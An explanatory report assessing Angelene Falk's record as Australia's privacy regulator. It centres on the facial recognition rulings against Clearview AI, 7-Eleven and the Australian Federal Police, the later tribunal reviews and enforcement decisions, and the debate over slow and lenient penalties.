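# Assessments of Angelene Falk's Record as Australia's Privacy Regulator, 2018–2024

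## What did Falk decide about facial recognition, and who praised it?

Angelene Falk headed the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), Australia's federal regulator for privacy and freedom of information, from 2018 to August 2024. For most of that time she was also Privacy Commissioner, and in that role she decided whether companies and government agencies had broken the Privacy Act 1988, the federal law on handling personal information. In late 2021 she published three rulings on facial recognition, against the convenience-store chain 7-Eleven, the American company Clearview AI and the Australian Federal Police. Most outside judgements of her record on new technology begin with those rulings.

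### The office and its powers

Falk had been deputy commissioner for two years when her predecessor, Timothy Pilgrim, retired in March 2018. She filled in while the government looked for a successor. In August, the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, gave her the job for three years, iTnews reported. In August 2021 the OAIC (2021) announced a second term, to August 2024. In November 2023 she told the government that she would not seek a third, according to the OAIC (2023).

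By then the government was splitting up Falk's job. Funding cuts in 2015 had led to the loss of the separate privacy and freedom of information commissioners, according to Information Age, and the Labor Party had promised to bring them back. Carly Kind, who had run the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, became Privacy Commissioner in late February 2024. Privacy decisions after that are therefore mainly Kind's, though Falk ran the agency until August.

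The Privacy Act covers most federal agencies and, with some exceptions, organisations that turn over more than A$3 million a year. Its core is a set of numbered rules, the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs). The commissioner can investigate a possible breach of them after a complaint or on her own initiative. If she finds a breach, she can issue a determination, a formal decision with orders attached. After an own-initiative investigation, according to *Commissioner initiated investigation into 7-Eleven Stores Pty Ltd (Privacy)* (Falk, 2021), she can tell the organisation not to repeat the conduct, set steps it must take by a deadline, require it to make good any loss, award compensation, or declare that no further action is appropriate. The Act does not include fines among these options, so Falk could not impose one. The losing side has 28 days to ask a review tribunal to decide the matter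 again on its merits.

If an organisation ignores a determination, the commissioner has to go to court under section 55A of the Act to enforce it. The court considers afresh whether a breach took place before it orders anything.

The regulator seeks fines in a different kind of case, the civil penalty proceeding, by asking a judge to punish a "serious or repeated" interference with privacy. Until December 2022, a court could fine a company at most A$2.22 million for each contravention. Parliament then raised the maximum to the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company gained from the breach. If a court cannot put a value on the benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover over the period of the breach. The new maximum does not apply to earlier conduct.

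The old rules applied to all three facial recognition rulings. In *Privacy watchdog finds Clearview AI breached the privacy of Australians*, Sadler pointed out that Falk had not asked a court to fine Clearview, and that the government had announced heavier penalties nearly three years earlier but had not yet made them law.

### Clearview AI

Clearview sold a search engine for faces, which *How to infringe the Privacy rights of millions of Australians* (Kneller and Pace, 2021) describes step by step. A program crawled the web, including social media, and copied pictures of people along with the address and title of each page. A machine-learning model turned each face into a string of numbers, called a biometric template, which the company stored with the picture. When a customer uploaded a photograph, the software made a template of that face, compared it with the stored ones and returned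 thumbnails of the closest matches, each with a link to its source. A police officer with a photograph of a stranger could follow the links and perhaps find a name. The database held at least three billion images. By the time of the ruling, Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, was boasting of more than ten billion, according to Gizmodo's *Clearview AI Forced to Cease Data Scraping Operations in Australia*.

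The federal police and the police forces of Victoria, Queensland and South Australia took free trials. The OAIC began asking questions in January 2020, opened a formal investigation in March and made it a joint one in July with the British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. The OAIC (2021) explained that the two offices gathered evidence together but reached their conclusions separately because each had to apply its own country's law. Falk signed her determination on 14 October 2021 and published it on 3 November.

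Clearview denied that the Act applied to it. A foreign company falls under the Act only if it has an "Australian link". Allens' *Ever expanding jurisdiction* (2023) explains that in 2021 this meant carrying on a business in Australia and collecting or holding personal information there. Clearview argued that downloading publicly available pictures inside the United States was not doing business in Australia. Falk pointed to the scraping of Australians' photographs and to the police trials. In a passage quoted in iTnews' *Cop-used Clearview AI breached Australians' privacy, investigation finds*, she called it "immaterial" that no force had become a paying customer, since Clearview ran the trials to sell accounts. Clearview also claimed the exemption for small businesses, saying its turnover was less than A$3 million, but gave her no evidence of this.

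Clearview's other threshold argument was that it held no personal information, because its templates told faces apart without identifying whose they were. Three Australian academics, Richardson, Goldenfein and Andrejevic (2022), summarise Falk's answer in *Op-ed*. She reasoned that a picture of a face is about the person in it, and that the person is reasonably identifiable because identification is the service Clearview provides.

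Because the Act applied to Clearview, the company had to comply with APP 3.3, which generally forbids an organisation to collect sensitive information, including biometric templates, without consent. Falk considered the exceptions for threats to life and public safety and found that they did not apply. On consent, she held that uploading a picture of oneself "does not unambiguously indicate agreement" to its collection by an unknown company for commercial ends. Many social media companies ban scraping in their published policies, so their users had, if anything, reason to expect that their pictures would not be collected this way.

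Falk found a second breach because Clearview had collected the information unfairly, and the Act requires fair means as well as consent. The people in the database did not know about the collection and could not reasonably have expected it. The information was sensitive, only a small fraction of those people would ever be connected to a police investigation, and the purpose was ultimately commercial, even if the customers were police.

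Falk considered whether Clearview's intrusion on privacy was necessary, legitimate and proportionate, given the public benefit, and decided that it was not. The OAIC (2021) gave her reasons in its announcement. People cannot replace their faces after a thief copies the templates, and a false match can make an innocent person a suspect. Users could search for children and victims of crime, and Australians who believe they are under surveillance may feel less free. She also noted that Clearview's patent application mentioned dating, retail and dispensing social benefits, which have little to do with solving crimes.

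The three remaining breaches were more procedural. Clearview had not taken reasonable steps to notify people that it was collecting their information, to make sure the information it disclosed was accurate, or to set up practices and systems for complying with the principles.

Falk ordered Clearview to stop collecting images and templates from individuals in Australia, destroy those it had, and confirm within 90 days that it had done both. Clearview had already ended its Australian trials by March 2020 and was refusing new accounts from the country, so an order to stop selling there would have changed little. Falk was concerned about the database because she had seen no evidence that the company was taking steps to stop collecting Australians' images or showing them to customers elsewhere.

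### 7-Eleven

Falk had signed the 7-Eleven determination two weeks earlier, on 29 September 2021. It concerned a much more modest use of the technology. From June 2020 to August 2021, customers in 700 stores could fill in a survey about their visit on a tablet. The tablet's camera photographed each respondent when they first touched the screen and again when they finished. The tablet sent the pictures to a server, where a contractor's software estimated the customer's age and gender and converted the face into a template, or "faceprint". The software then compared the faceprint with all the others from the same tablet over the previous 20 hours. A close match suggested that somebody was answering more than once. 7-Eleven gave the example of a shop worker posing as a satisfied customer. By March 2021 customers had completed about 1.6 million surveys.

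7-Eleven argued that it was not identifying anyone, that the contractor held the images, and that customers who objected could avoid the tablet or the store. Falk accepted that using the tablet was voluntary but rejected the other arguments. She reasoned that the tablets were in 7-Eleven's stores for the company's own purposes, and that it had contractual control over the data. She also found that a faceprint that could distinguish one customer from others on the server made that customer identifiable, even if nobody knew their name.

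The company also relied on notices at its doors and on its online privacy policy. All three versions of the notice showed what looked like a security camera, and only one mentioned facial recognition. Falk thought a shopper could easily take them for ordinary CCTV warnings. There was no notice on or near the tablet. The privacy policy said that 7-Eleven collected biometric information for "identity verification", which was not what the tablets were doing, and did not connect this collection with the survey. Valid consent has to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and come from someone able to give it. Customers who did not know that the tablet was photographing them could hardly have given informed consent. A better privacy policy would not have fixed this, because in Falk's view a company cannot infer consent from having published one. A notice on or beside the screen, before the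 first photograph, would have been cheap and practical.

Better notices might still not have made the scheme lawful. APP 3.3 also requires that the collection be reasonably necessary for the organisation's functions, and this part of the ruling applies most broadly to other retailers. Falk agreed that a shop may legitimately want to know what its customers think. But 7-Eleven could have asked them whether they had already answered and what age group they were in. It had done no privacy impact assessment, a written study of a project's risks to privacy. It had never received a count of the suspect responses, so it could not show how common they were. Falk concluded that the faceprints were at most helpful or convenient.

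7-Eleven had the cameras switched off after seeing the OAIC's preliminary view in August 2021, so Falk ordered it not to repeat the conduct and to destroy the faceprints within 90 days. In April 2023, however, the company reported that its contractor had accidentally turned facial image capture back on in 54 stores for about a year, capturing 45,874 images. The OAIC accepted that this was inadvertent, noted that 7-Eleven had reported it voluntarily and added safeguards, and closed the case without further action.

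### The Australian Federal Police

The third ruling concerned the Australian Federal Police (AFP), which had used Clearview's tool. OAIC's *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021), published on 16 December, describes free trials by members of the AFP-led Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation between November 2019 and January 2020. They uploaded faces to see how well the tool worked and, in some cases, to look for suspects and victims in live investigations. The police had not done a privacy impact assessment, which a binding code requires of government agencies for every high-risk project.

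Barnold Law's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) reproduces long passages of the determination. According to these passages, ten members of the centre had registered for accounts, and none had carried out even the preliminary check that shows whether an assessment is needed. The force kept no logs of access to the tool, and for many uploads it could not say which picture its officers had used. A January 2020 press report cited a police spokesperson as saying that the force did not use Clearview. The next month the force refused three freedom of information requests, saying it had found no relevant information.

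Falk found breaches of the code and of APP 1.2, which requires an organisation to have practices and systems for complying with the rules. She did not rule out police use of facial recognition, and said it may bring public benefit with proper safeguards. The police told her they were reviewing their procedures, but she thought they had not shown how the changes would prevent a repeat. She ordered them to bring in an independent assessor who would report to the OAIC, and to give relevant staff updated privacy training. Barnold Law thought the determination was somewhat late and its effect uncertain, and regretted that Falk had not used it to press for better handling of information requests.

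### Who praised the rulings

Few named sources praised Falk, and most of those who did had reservations or an interest in the matter. The clearest praise came from Richardson and colleagues, who wrote in June 2022 that the commissioner "should be applauded" for reading Australian law in a way that made companies' use of facial recognition a privacy violation. They valued her interpretation because it applied a statute designed for other technologies to this one.

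In the same sentence, Richardson and colleagues doubted whether her reasoning would survive an appeal or apply to other systems. They thought the Clearview case fairly clear, because the company was building an identification system and kept its images indefinitely. They called the 7-Eleven finding "somewhat less robust". It rested on the idea that singling a person out from a group is enough to identify them, which no Australian court had squarely endorsed. In a 2017 case involving the telecoms company Telstra, the Federal Court had read the definition of personal information rather narrowly. A system that only guesses a shopper's age or mood, and keeps no image or template, might fall outside the Act altogether. Richardson and colleagues wanted Parliament to consider specific rules for biometrics.

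Elizabeth Denham, then the British Information Commissioner and a partner in the joint investigation, valued the cooperation across borders and said the investigation would protect consumers in both countries. Dudley Kneller and Antoine Pace, partners at the law firm Gadens, saw a strong message to technology platforms and a shift at the regulator from education towards enforcement, but wondered whether the shift would last.

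Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, thought the Clearview determination should give pause to police forces and companies using such services. His larger point, as Sadler reported in *Facial recognition ruling a warning to government*, was that Australia needed legislation. Falk had looked only at privacy, and Santow thought strong consequences for those who cause harm were missing. The warmest industry praise came from Avi Golan, chief executive of Oosto, a competing facial recognition vendor. In a statement carried by Biometric Update's *Oosto backs call for scraped biometrics deletion; Clearview fires back*, he endorsed the decision and added that vendors should supply their software with an empty database. This is a serious position on privacy, but it also suits Oosto's commercial interests, since the company does not trade on scraped photographs.

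Comparable statements from digital rights groups are hard to find. The consumer group CHOICE published the article by Richardson and colleagues, but that does not mean it endorsed the article. The OAIC (2022) opened investigations into the retailers Bunnings and Kmart after CHOICE published its own report on facial recognition in shops.

None of this amounts to approval of Falk's six years in office. Porter commended her experience and "track record" when he appointed her in 2018, before she had a record as commissioner. His successor, Michaelia Cash, announced Falk's second term on 6 August 2021, nearly eight weeks before Falk signed the first of the three determinations, so the reappointment cannot have been a reward for them. Falk herself made the remarks about growth and achievement in the OAIC's notice of her coming departure.

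### Clearview's answer

Clearview rejected the ruling on the day it appeared. Its Australian lawyer, Mark Love, told Reuters that Falk had misunderstood the business and lacked jurisdiction, and that the company had no Australian users (Kaye, 2021, *Australia says U.S. facial recognition software firm Clearview breached privacy law*). The last point was probably true by then, but it did not address the finding that Clearview was still collecting images of Australians' faces.

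Ton-That, who grew up in Australia, said that he was disheartened. He told Biometric Update that his company collected only public data from the open internet, and that a large database was essential for investigating crimes after the fact because it made a correct match more likely and a false match less likely. The need for a large database was Clearview's best argument, since it concerned the public benefit that Falk had to weigh. But a bigger database also contains more lookalikes, which weakens the claim about false matches. APP 3.3 also has no general exception for publicly available material, so the fact that a photograph is public does not settle the matter.

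The sharpest outside attack came from Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In ITIF's *Crikey, Those Aussies Are Having Winge About Facial Recognition* (2021), he called Falk's stance in the Clearview and 7-Eleven cases "extreme" and warned that it would deter companies working with new technology. He also asked how Clearview could know which of its billions of faces were Australian, and predicted that the OAIC would be unable to enforce its rules abroad. He wanted Parliament to consider narrowing the Act if the OAIC would not reconsider, which suggests that Falk may have read the existing Act correctly. His practical objections are harder to dismiss. Clearview applied for tribunal review on 3 November 2021 but withdrew in August 2023, leaving the determination in force. A year later, in OAIC's *Statement on Clearview AI* (2024), Kind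 announced that she would take no further action against the company.

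## Did the Clearview ruling bind a company based abroad?

The ruling did bind Clearview in law. In May 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal agreed with Falk that the Privacy Act applied to Clearview and that the company had broken it, though on narrower grounds than hers. Getting Clearview to comply was harder, and in mid-2024 the OAIC decided not to seek enforcement in court.

### The tribunal's reasoning

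Clearview had no office or servers in Australia and had earned no revenue there. Senior Member O'Donovan, who heard the case, therefore had to decide what "carrying on business" in the country could mean for such a company. Allens explains that a foreign company without premises in Australia carries on business there if it repeatedly performs acts in the country that make up or support its business transactions. Those acts need not be commercial in themselves, and a machine can perform them with nobody present.

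Bright Law's *When is a foreign company subject to Australian privacy law?* quotes the central passage. O'Donovan divided Clearview's business into collecting images, building software to search them, and finding police forces that would pay for searches. The second and third parts depended on the first. Clearview's program requested pictures from servers worldwide, including some in Australia, and each request that an Australian server answered was one of the transactions its business relied on. "The image acquisition transactions are the foundation of the business," O'Donovan wrote. It did not matter that nearly everything else happened in the United States, or that Clearview might have operated without its Australian pictures.

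The tribunal rejected two wider arguments from the OAIC. A woman in Perth might post a photograph on a global social network, which stores it on a server in America, where Clearview copies it. O'Donovan regarded that copying as a transaction between two overseas computers, because the woman's part was already over. He also found that a web address ending in ".au" made no difference if the server was abroad.

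These limits matter because many photographs of Australians are stored on foreign servers. Bright Law notes that Clearview could move beyond the Act's reach if it stopped collecting images from servers in Australia. On that reasoning, the company could have reprogrammed its crawler to copy Australian faces only from servers elsewhere, and it would not have had to answer to the Australian regulator for its later conduct.

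O'Donovan found that Clearview also met the second part of the old Australian link test, which required a company to collect or hold information in Australia, because Australian servers had sent it the pictures. Parliament had removed that part in December 2022, while the case was under way. According to Allens, the change was meant to cover companies that do business in Australia but receive their data from an affiliate overseas. O'Donovan applied both versions of the test and reached the same result, so Falk's case did not depend on the amendment.

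The amendment seems to have gone further than its drafters intended. Once a company has an Australian link, the Act now covers its handling of anyone's personal information, wherever they live. A Canadian's data in a Canadian office would fall under Australian rules if the company also did business in Sydney. Allens says this effect is generally acknowledged to be unintended. In *The decision is clear*, Kneller, Lynch and Pace (2023) also thought the test might now be too broad and wanted it to keep requiring some connection with Australia. The Attorney-General's Department had already suggested consulting on such a requirement in its review of the Act in February 2023.

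### Which findings survived

Kneller and colleagues report that the tribunal rejected Clearview's claim to the small-business exemption because the company's turnover exceeded A$3 million and, separately, because it disclosed personal information to others for a benefit.

Falk won the main point on the merits. O'Donovan held that a picture of a face becomes sensitive information once a company acquires and uses it for biometric identification, so Clearview needed consent under APP 3.3 and did not have it. The breach of APP 1.2, on practices and systems, followed from that. Lander & Rogers' *Case study* reports that the tribunal found no breach of two other principles, on fair collection and on notifying people. Its list of issues does not include Falk's remaining finding, on accuracy.

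Falk had reasoned that secret, indiscriminate collection of sensitive information was unfair as well as unauthorised. The tribunal disagreed on fairness, in a ruling the legal publisher Practical Law covered under the headline *AAT finds Clearview, AI Inc bound by Privacy Act* (2023). Had Falk's view prevailed, it would have been useful against scrapers of ordinary personal information, which under the Act must be collected by fair means but generally without any need for consent.

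Clearview withdrew its application on 8 August 2023 (some reports wrongly give 2024), before the tribunal had held a hearing on what orders to make. O'Donovan had published findings but had not replaced Falk's determination, so the original stands in full, including the finding of unfair collection that O'Donovan had rejected.

### How the OAIC decided not to sue

By early 2024, journalists were asking whether Clearview was still collecting images of Australians' faces. OAIC (2024) pointed out that their reports relied on what the company had told the tribunal in 2023, not on new information. But Clearview's own account was good evidence of what it had been doing in 2023.

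Internal emails that the OAIC later released under freedom of information law show that on 3 April 2024 Falk and Kind asked the office's lawyers for the full cost of enforcing the determination in court under section 55A, the expert evidence it would require, and a timetable. On 29 May the Greens senator David Shoebridge asked at a Senate hearing whether Clearview had complied with the orders or agreed to do so. Kind replied that the office was looking into it, and that the question was hard to answer because Clearview had no presence in Australia and compliance was "a technical matter".

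The lawyers' paper went to the OAIC's Strategic Regulatory Committee for its meeting on 25 June. That morning Kind wrote to Falk that she was "a bit confused", because the legal team seemed to have obtained expert evidence and further advice from counsel when the commissioners had asked for estimates. Early in the afternoon Falk asked one of the lawyers whether the paper answered the April questions, and he replied within half an hour.

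| | Clearview contests the case | Clearview stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | A$550,000 | A$210,000 |
| Time to judgment | At least one to two years | No estimate given |

The figures covered the government's solicitors, barristers and most of the expert fees. The solicitors could draft a claim within three weeks and an application to serve it overseas in another two, though a dispute over service had taken about two months in the OAIC's case against Facebook. Falk also asked what the technical report from the security firm CyberCX had cost, and was told A$20,000 plus some related legal work. She passed the estimates to Kind and to Elizabeth Tydd, the freedom of information commissioner.

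At A$550,000, a contested case would have taken between 1.1 and 1.8 per cent of the OAIC's annual budget, which was very roughly A$30 million to A$50 million. An uncontested case would have taken between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent. The contested cost would also have been spread over two or more years. The OAIC could have found the money, but only by taking it from other work at a time when staff were writing of a "reduced budgetary environment". On the same day, Falk supported asking for a paper on the projected cost, timing and recommended outcome of every remaining investigation the office had begun on its own initiative. A week later, a note marked with Kind's initials set out options for a possible case over Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram data to train AI models.

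By 1 July the lawyers were referring to "the decision not to progress enforcement in the courts". In August Kind said the committee had made the decision in July. The dates probably differ because the office ruled out litigation at or soon after the June meeting, then took some weeks to decide whether to do anything else. On 12 July a senior official wrote that Kind was leaning towards closing the matter but wanted to talk to Falk before reaching a firm view.

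The emails contain several practical reasons for stopping. The official who proposed closing the case cited the legal team's view that there was a "lack of practical benefit" in going further. A draft statement in August had Kind say that she had no evidence Clearview had breached the determination, and that the limits of current technology made it difficult to establish whether the company was still operating in Australia. This was a serious obstacle because the OAIC would have had to prove the breach afresh and could not simply have relied on the tribunal's reasons.

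Clearview's ability to pay was also in doubt. Days before the committee met, the company had settled a group of American privacy lawsuits in Illinois by offering the plaintiffs a share of its future value. Lawyers valued that share at more than US$50 million. OAIC staff noted the mediator's explanation that Clearview could not have paid a judgment and might have run out of money before a trial ended. They added that a regulator could not make such a deal.

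The committee's papers also included a recent Federal Court judgment, *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*. Australia's online safety regulator had wanted the social media company X to hide 65 posts of a stabbing video from users worldwide. Justice Kennett declined to extend a temporary injunction, partly because experts agreed that an American court would not enforce it. "Courts rightly hesitate to make orders that cannot be enforced," he wrote. Kind pointed her colleagues to an article about the case as relevant to Clearview.

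The comparison is imperfect. Kennett's main objection was that the regulator in that case was trying to decide what people in other countries could see, whereas Falk had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of the faces of people in Australia. He was also considering a temporary order, while the OAIC would have been seeking a final one. He observed that an order's educational or deterrent value can sometimes matter when a court frames final orders.

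Only the outline of Falk's role is known. She asked for the figures, circulated them and, on 14 August, suggested changes to a draft announcement, preferring to "keep this simple". Her short version stated that the OAIC did not intend to take further action "at this time". She was editing a text for Kind to issue, so the email does not show what she herself would have chosen. The lawyers' recommendation is covered by legal privilege.

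### Kind's reasons and the case against them

Kind published the outcome on 21 August 2024, after Falk had left. Kind called Clearview's practices "troubling" but was not satisfied that further action was warranted. She doubted that the OAIC should devote more resources to a company that it had already investigated, and that had faced regulators in at least three other places and a class action in the United States.

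In an earlier draft, Kind mentioned the difficulty of using her powers across borders, the technological limits on protecting Australians' information overseas, and the courts' reluctance to grant injunctions they cannot enforce. She also wrote that new policies and laws might be needed. The published statement included none of this. The lawyers had been uneasy about drawing attention to the office's limitations. They were also uneasy about warning people off Clearview by name, because doing so might suggest that the company was still breaking the law while the regulator did nothing.

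Shoebridge and Rita Matulionyte, a legal scholar at Macquarie University, were among the decision's critics. Much in the published reasons is open to criticism. Proceedings in other countries are a poor substitute for enforcement in Australia, because a French order protects people in France, the Illinois settlement compensates Americans, and neither obliges Clearview to delete an Australian's photograph. The OAIC also never properly answered Shoebridge's question from May. In its written reply in July, it told him that Clearview was "required to provide confirmation of its compliance", but not whether the company had done so, nearly three years after Falk gave it 90 days.

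Other companies would also learn from how the case ended. Clearview had fought it for 21 months, lost on the main issues, withdrawn before the tribunal could make orders, and then faced no further action. An uncontested hearing seems quite possible given that withdrawal, and would have cost less than half as much as a contested one. A court order would have carried the threat of contempt, though mainly for people with property in Australia or plans to travel there.

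Kind's decision was still defensible. She had to weigh a small chance of changing Clearview's behaviour against the other work her staff could do in two years. Her explanation was weaker than the decision because she left out the best reasons for it.

### What happened to the fines abroad

European regulators fined Clearview heavily, which Falk had not done. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each imposed €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was obeying the order that came with the fine. The Dutch authority announced a further €30.5 million in September 2024, two weeks after Kind closed her case. The penalties total about €96 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of it.

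Some European regulators fined Clearview, but Austria's took an approach closer to Falk's and issued orders without a fine. In May 2023, acting on one person's complaint, it told Clearview to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the European Union, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators.

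Britain is the nearest comparison, since the British and Australian regulators had gathered their evidence together. In May 2022 the British Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. The First-tier Tribunal overturned both in October 2023. Panopticon's *Clearview AI succeeds in jurisdictional appeal before the First-tier Tribunal* (2023), a notice by barristers who had acted for Clearview, explains that European and British data protection law did not apply to the processing because Clearview's customers were by then law enforcement and security agencies of foreign states. Biometric Update's *Narrow UK biometric data privacy win for Clearview* pointed out that the tribunal did not decide whether the service would otherwise have been unlawful.

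The regulator appealed, and in 2025 the Upper Tribunal found in its favour. *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* deals at length with the subject matter and territory that the legislation covers. The ruling did not make the fine payable. Clearview's challenge to the substance of the case went back to the First-tier Tribunal, according to Mondaq's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO in appeal*. More than three years after the penalty, the British case had still not settled whether Clearview had broken the law, a question on which the Australian tribunal gave its view in 2023.

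### Facebook and the value of a penalty

Falk did once take a foreign technology company to court. In March 2020 she sought a civil penalty from Facebook over Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained users' data through a personality quiz. She alleged that Facebook had exposed the information of 311,127 Australians to the quiz app. Only 53 of them had installed it, and most of the others were their friends.

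The case against Facebook was held up for three years by a preliminary dispute over whether the law applied to its American parent company. The parent objected that it did not carry on business in Australia, where users dealt with its Irish subsidiary. The Federal Court ruled against it in 2020, as did three appeal judges in February 2022. The appeal judges thought it arguable that the parent did business in the country, in part by placing cookies, small tracking files, on Australians' devices. Facebook then went to the High Court, where its *Appellant's submissions* argued that a foreign corporation could not carry on business in Australia if it had no commercial activities there and showed no other recognised signs of doing so.

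The High Court never ruled on the point, because it revoked permission to appeal in March 2023. Two months later, O'Donovan applied a test to Clearview that did not require the local acts to be commercial. The long Facebook case had therefore helped to establish the law that bound Clearview, even though no court had finally decided where Facebook's parent did business.

In December 2024, four months after Falk's departure, Facebook's parent, by then called Meta, settled without admitting liability and agreed to set up a A$50 million scheme to pay affected Australians. No judge imposed a fine. The maximum fine for the years in question was A$1.7 million per contravention, and no one knew how many contraventions a court would have counted.

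A fine would probably not have achieved much more against Clearview. The company had already left Australia, whereas Meta, with millions of users, advertisers to keep and a subsidiary there, could not simply leave. American courts generally decline to collect another country's penalties, and the European fines against Clearview do not seem to have brought in any money, though each was many times the A$2.22 million that an Australian court could have imposed for a single contravention.

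A penalty case might have served as some warning to companies with more to lose in Australia, and it would have put a judge's authority behind Falk's reading of the Act. Judging by the Facebook litigation, it would also have been slow. The legal pressure that visibly changed Clearview's business came from its home country, the United States. In 2022 the company settled an earlier Illinois case by agreeing to stop selling database access to private companies and individuals. The agreement still allowed it to supply American federal agencies, and police outside Illinois.

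## Was enforcement too slow and too lenient, and was funding to blame?

Clearview was largely beyond the reach of an Australian court, but critics complained that Falk rarely took other organisations to court either, though most were within reach. Greens senator David Shoebridge put the complaint to her in October 2023 at Senate Estimates, where senators question officials about their agencies' spending and performance. Falk told him that organisations had reported 1,748 data breaches to her office over the previous two financial years. She had not sought a penalty for any of them. Shoebridge asked what had "gone wrong" and said that "every part of your office is mired in endless delays".

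Electronic Frontiers Australia (2023), a digital rights group that had briefed Shoebridge, gave two different periods for the figure, the years since 2017 and "just two years". Wilson (2023), in *Not one Australian company has been fined despite 1,748 data breaches*, and Capital Brief's *'Endless delays'* both give two financial years, so the longer period looks like a mistake.

Falk answered that the absence of penalties reflected a "regulatory strategy" of using "the right tool in the right circumstances". She said the scheme requiring organisations to report serious data breaches had achieved its aim of letting the people affected protect themselves. Crikey reported that she denied the charge of endless delays, though she pointed to a broad remit and a very high workload. She promised outcomes "shortly" from her investigations of the telecoms company Optus, the health insurer Medibank,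 Australian Clinical Labs and the lender Latitude.

This is a reasonable answer for ordinary data breaches. A report to the OAIC shows that information got out, but does not prove that the organisation broke the law. Human error caused about a third of the breaches, and courts could impose fines only for "serious or repeated" interferences with privacy. The answer is less convincing for the worst cases. Electronic Frontiers Australia accepted that a regulator might go easy on companies for the first 12 months of a new duty, but mandatory reporting began in February 2018, so that period ended in early 2019.

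### Bunnings and Kmart

In June 2022 CHOICE reported that the hardware chain Bunnings and the discount department store Kmart, both owned by Wesfarmers, were using facial recognition on their customers. Falk opened investigations in July. The law firm Holding Redlich reported that she described the technology as a priority and noted that organisations paused its use once the public found out. By the time of the Estimates hearing the investigations had run for well over a year, and Electronic Frontiers Australia wondered whether the wait was another case of "chronic procrastination".

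Falk left in August 2024 without deciding the Bunnings or Kmart case. Kind ruled against Bunnings that November, about 28 months after the investigation opened, and against Kmart in August 2025, after about 37 months. Both investigations were slow compared with Falk's formal investigation of Clearview, which took 19 months.

Some of the delay is attributable to Kind, who was Privacy Commissioner for roughly nine months of the Bunnings case and 18 months of the Kmart case. Another investigation, which ran from 2021 to June 2026, took longer still. It found that Optus had violated people's privacy by listing their details in the White Pages telephone directory, according to So (2026), in *Optus found to have violated individuals' privacy in White Pages listing*.

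Bunnings took its case to the review tribunal, which held, on the most important point, that the company could use facial recognition for the limited purpose of fighting very significant retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. The tribunal gave weight to the size and layout of the stores, to repeat offenders, and to the sale of axes and drills in the stores. It also noted the company's steps to secure the data and limit how much it kept. *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026) dates the decision to 4 February 2026; a later OAIC notice puts it in March, after that article had appeared.

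Bunnings lost on two other points. The tribunal agreed with Kind that the company had not properly told customers about the system, and it found that Bunnings should have done a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, the OAIC reported. Kind said in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* that she had not appealed, so the Bunnings case is over. She advised retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". The tribunal has scheduled hearings in Kmart's challenge for early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

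The wait left retailers as well as shoppers without an answer. Falk's 7-Eleven ruling concerned customer surveys, so shops that wanted to catch violent offenders could not tell from it whether their purpose would justify the intrusion. But if Falk had ruled in 2023 as Kind did in 2024, she might well have lost the same point on review. The outcome does help her reputation in one respect, because the tribunal left standing the finding that the Act protects biometric information even when a system keeps it for milliseconds, which fits the broad reading she adopted in 2021.

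### The penalty cases

Under Falk, the OAIC began civil penalty proceedings against Facebook, Australian Clinical Labs and Medibank. None had led to a fine by the time she left.

The OAIC sued Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, in early November 2023, within about two weeks of the Estimates hearing. Electronic Frontiers Australia took this as proof that pressure worked. The pressure may have hastened the filing, but it cannot have created the case, because OAIC's *Inquiry into the operation of Commonwealth FOI laws* (2023), briefing papers for Falk's appearance at a Senate inquiry that August, already lists the investigation among those for which the office had hired outside lawyers.

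The OAIC alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of about 21.5 million people and had broken the rules on reporting breaches (*Senate Estimates opening statement March 2024*, 2024). On 8 October 2025, Justice Halley ordered the company to pay A$5.8 million in civil penalties. The OAIC describes these as the first ordered under the Privacy Act, which had by then been in force for 37 years. No court had previously considered the Act's main security principle or its penalty provisions, according to MinterEllison's *Landmark decision*.

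The fine was small partly because the conduct occurred before the maximum was raised. The law firm Gadens reports that the court considered A$5.8 million "manifestly inadequate" had the company not already been improving its security. The case also took nearly two years from filing to judgment. At that pace, Falk would probably have had to sue over a data breach by mid-2022 to obtain a fine before August 2024.

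The Medibank case is further from being resolved. The OAIC sued on 5 June 2024, alleging that the insurer failed to take reasonable steps to protect the information of 9.7 million Australians between March 2021 and October 2022 (OAIC, 2024). The investigation had taken place under Falk, but Elizabeth Tydd was acting commissioner when the office filed, according to iTnews' *Medibank taken to court by Australia's privacy watchdog*. Medibank said it would defend itself. The OAIC was still pursuing the penalty when MinterEllison wrote about the Clinical Labs judgment. *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (Maguire, 2026) reports that a judge has since set a class action over the same breach for trial in that month.

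Falk's "shortly" therefore meant a couple of weeks for Australian Clinical Labs, more than seven months for Medibank and nearly two years for Optus, which the OAIC did not sue until August 2025, a year after she had left. The critics described the results of her term accurately. Whether she could have done much better depends on her legal powers and resources.

### The powers Falk wanted

Falk herself had told the government that her powers were too weak. In a submission to its review of the Privacy Act, she asked for the power to issue public infringement notices, which would let the OAIC impose financial penalties without first going to court. Sadler, in *Privacy chief wants to carry a bigger stick*, quotes her warning that determinations might "lack strength" compared with the financial penalties available to other regulators. She did not want companies to treat breaches as "a cost of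 doing business". In a later submission, she asked for lower tiers of fines for conduct that was neither serious nor repeated.

She also wanted more freedom to choose her cases. She wrote that the OAIC had to investigate every complaint it received, which took up staff time that could have been spent looking for problems across a whole industry. She also asked for more money and suggested that Australia look at Britain, where organisations that handle personal data pay a fee towards the regulator's costs.

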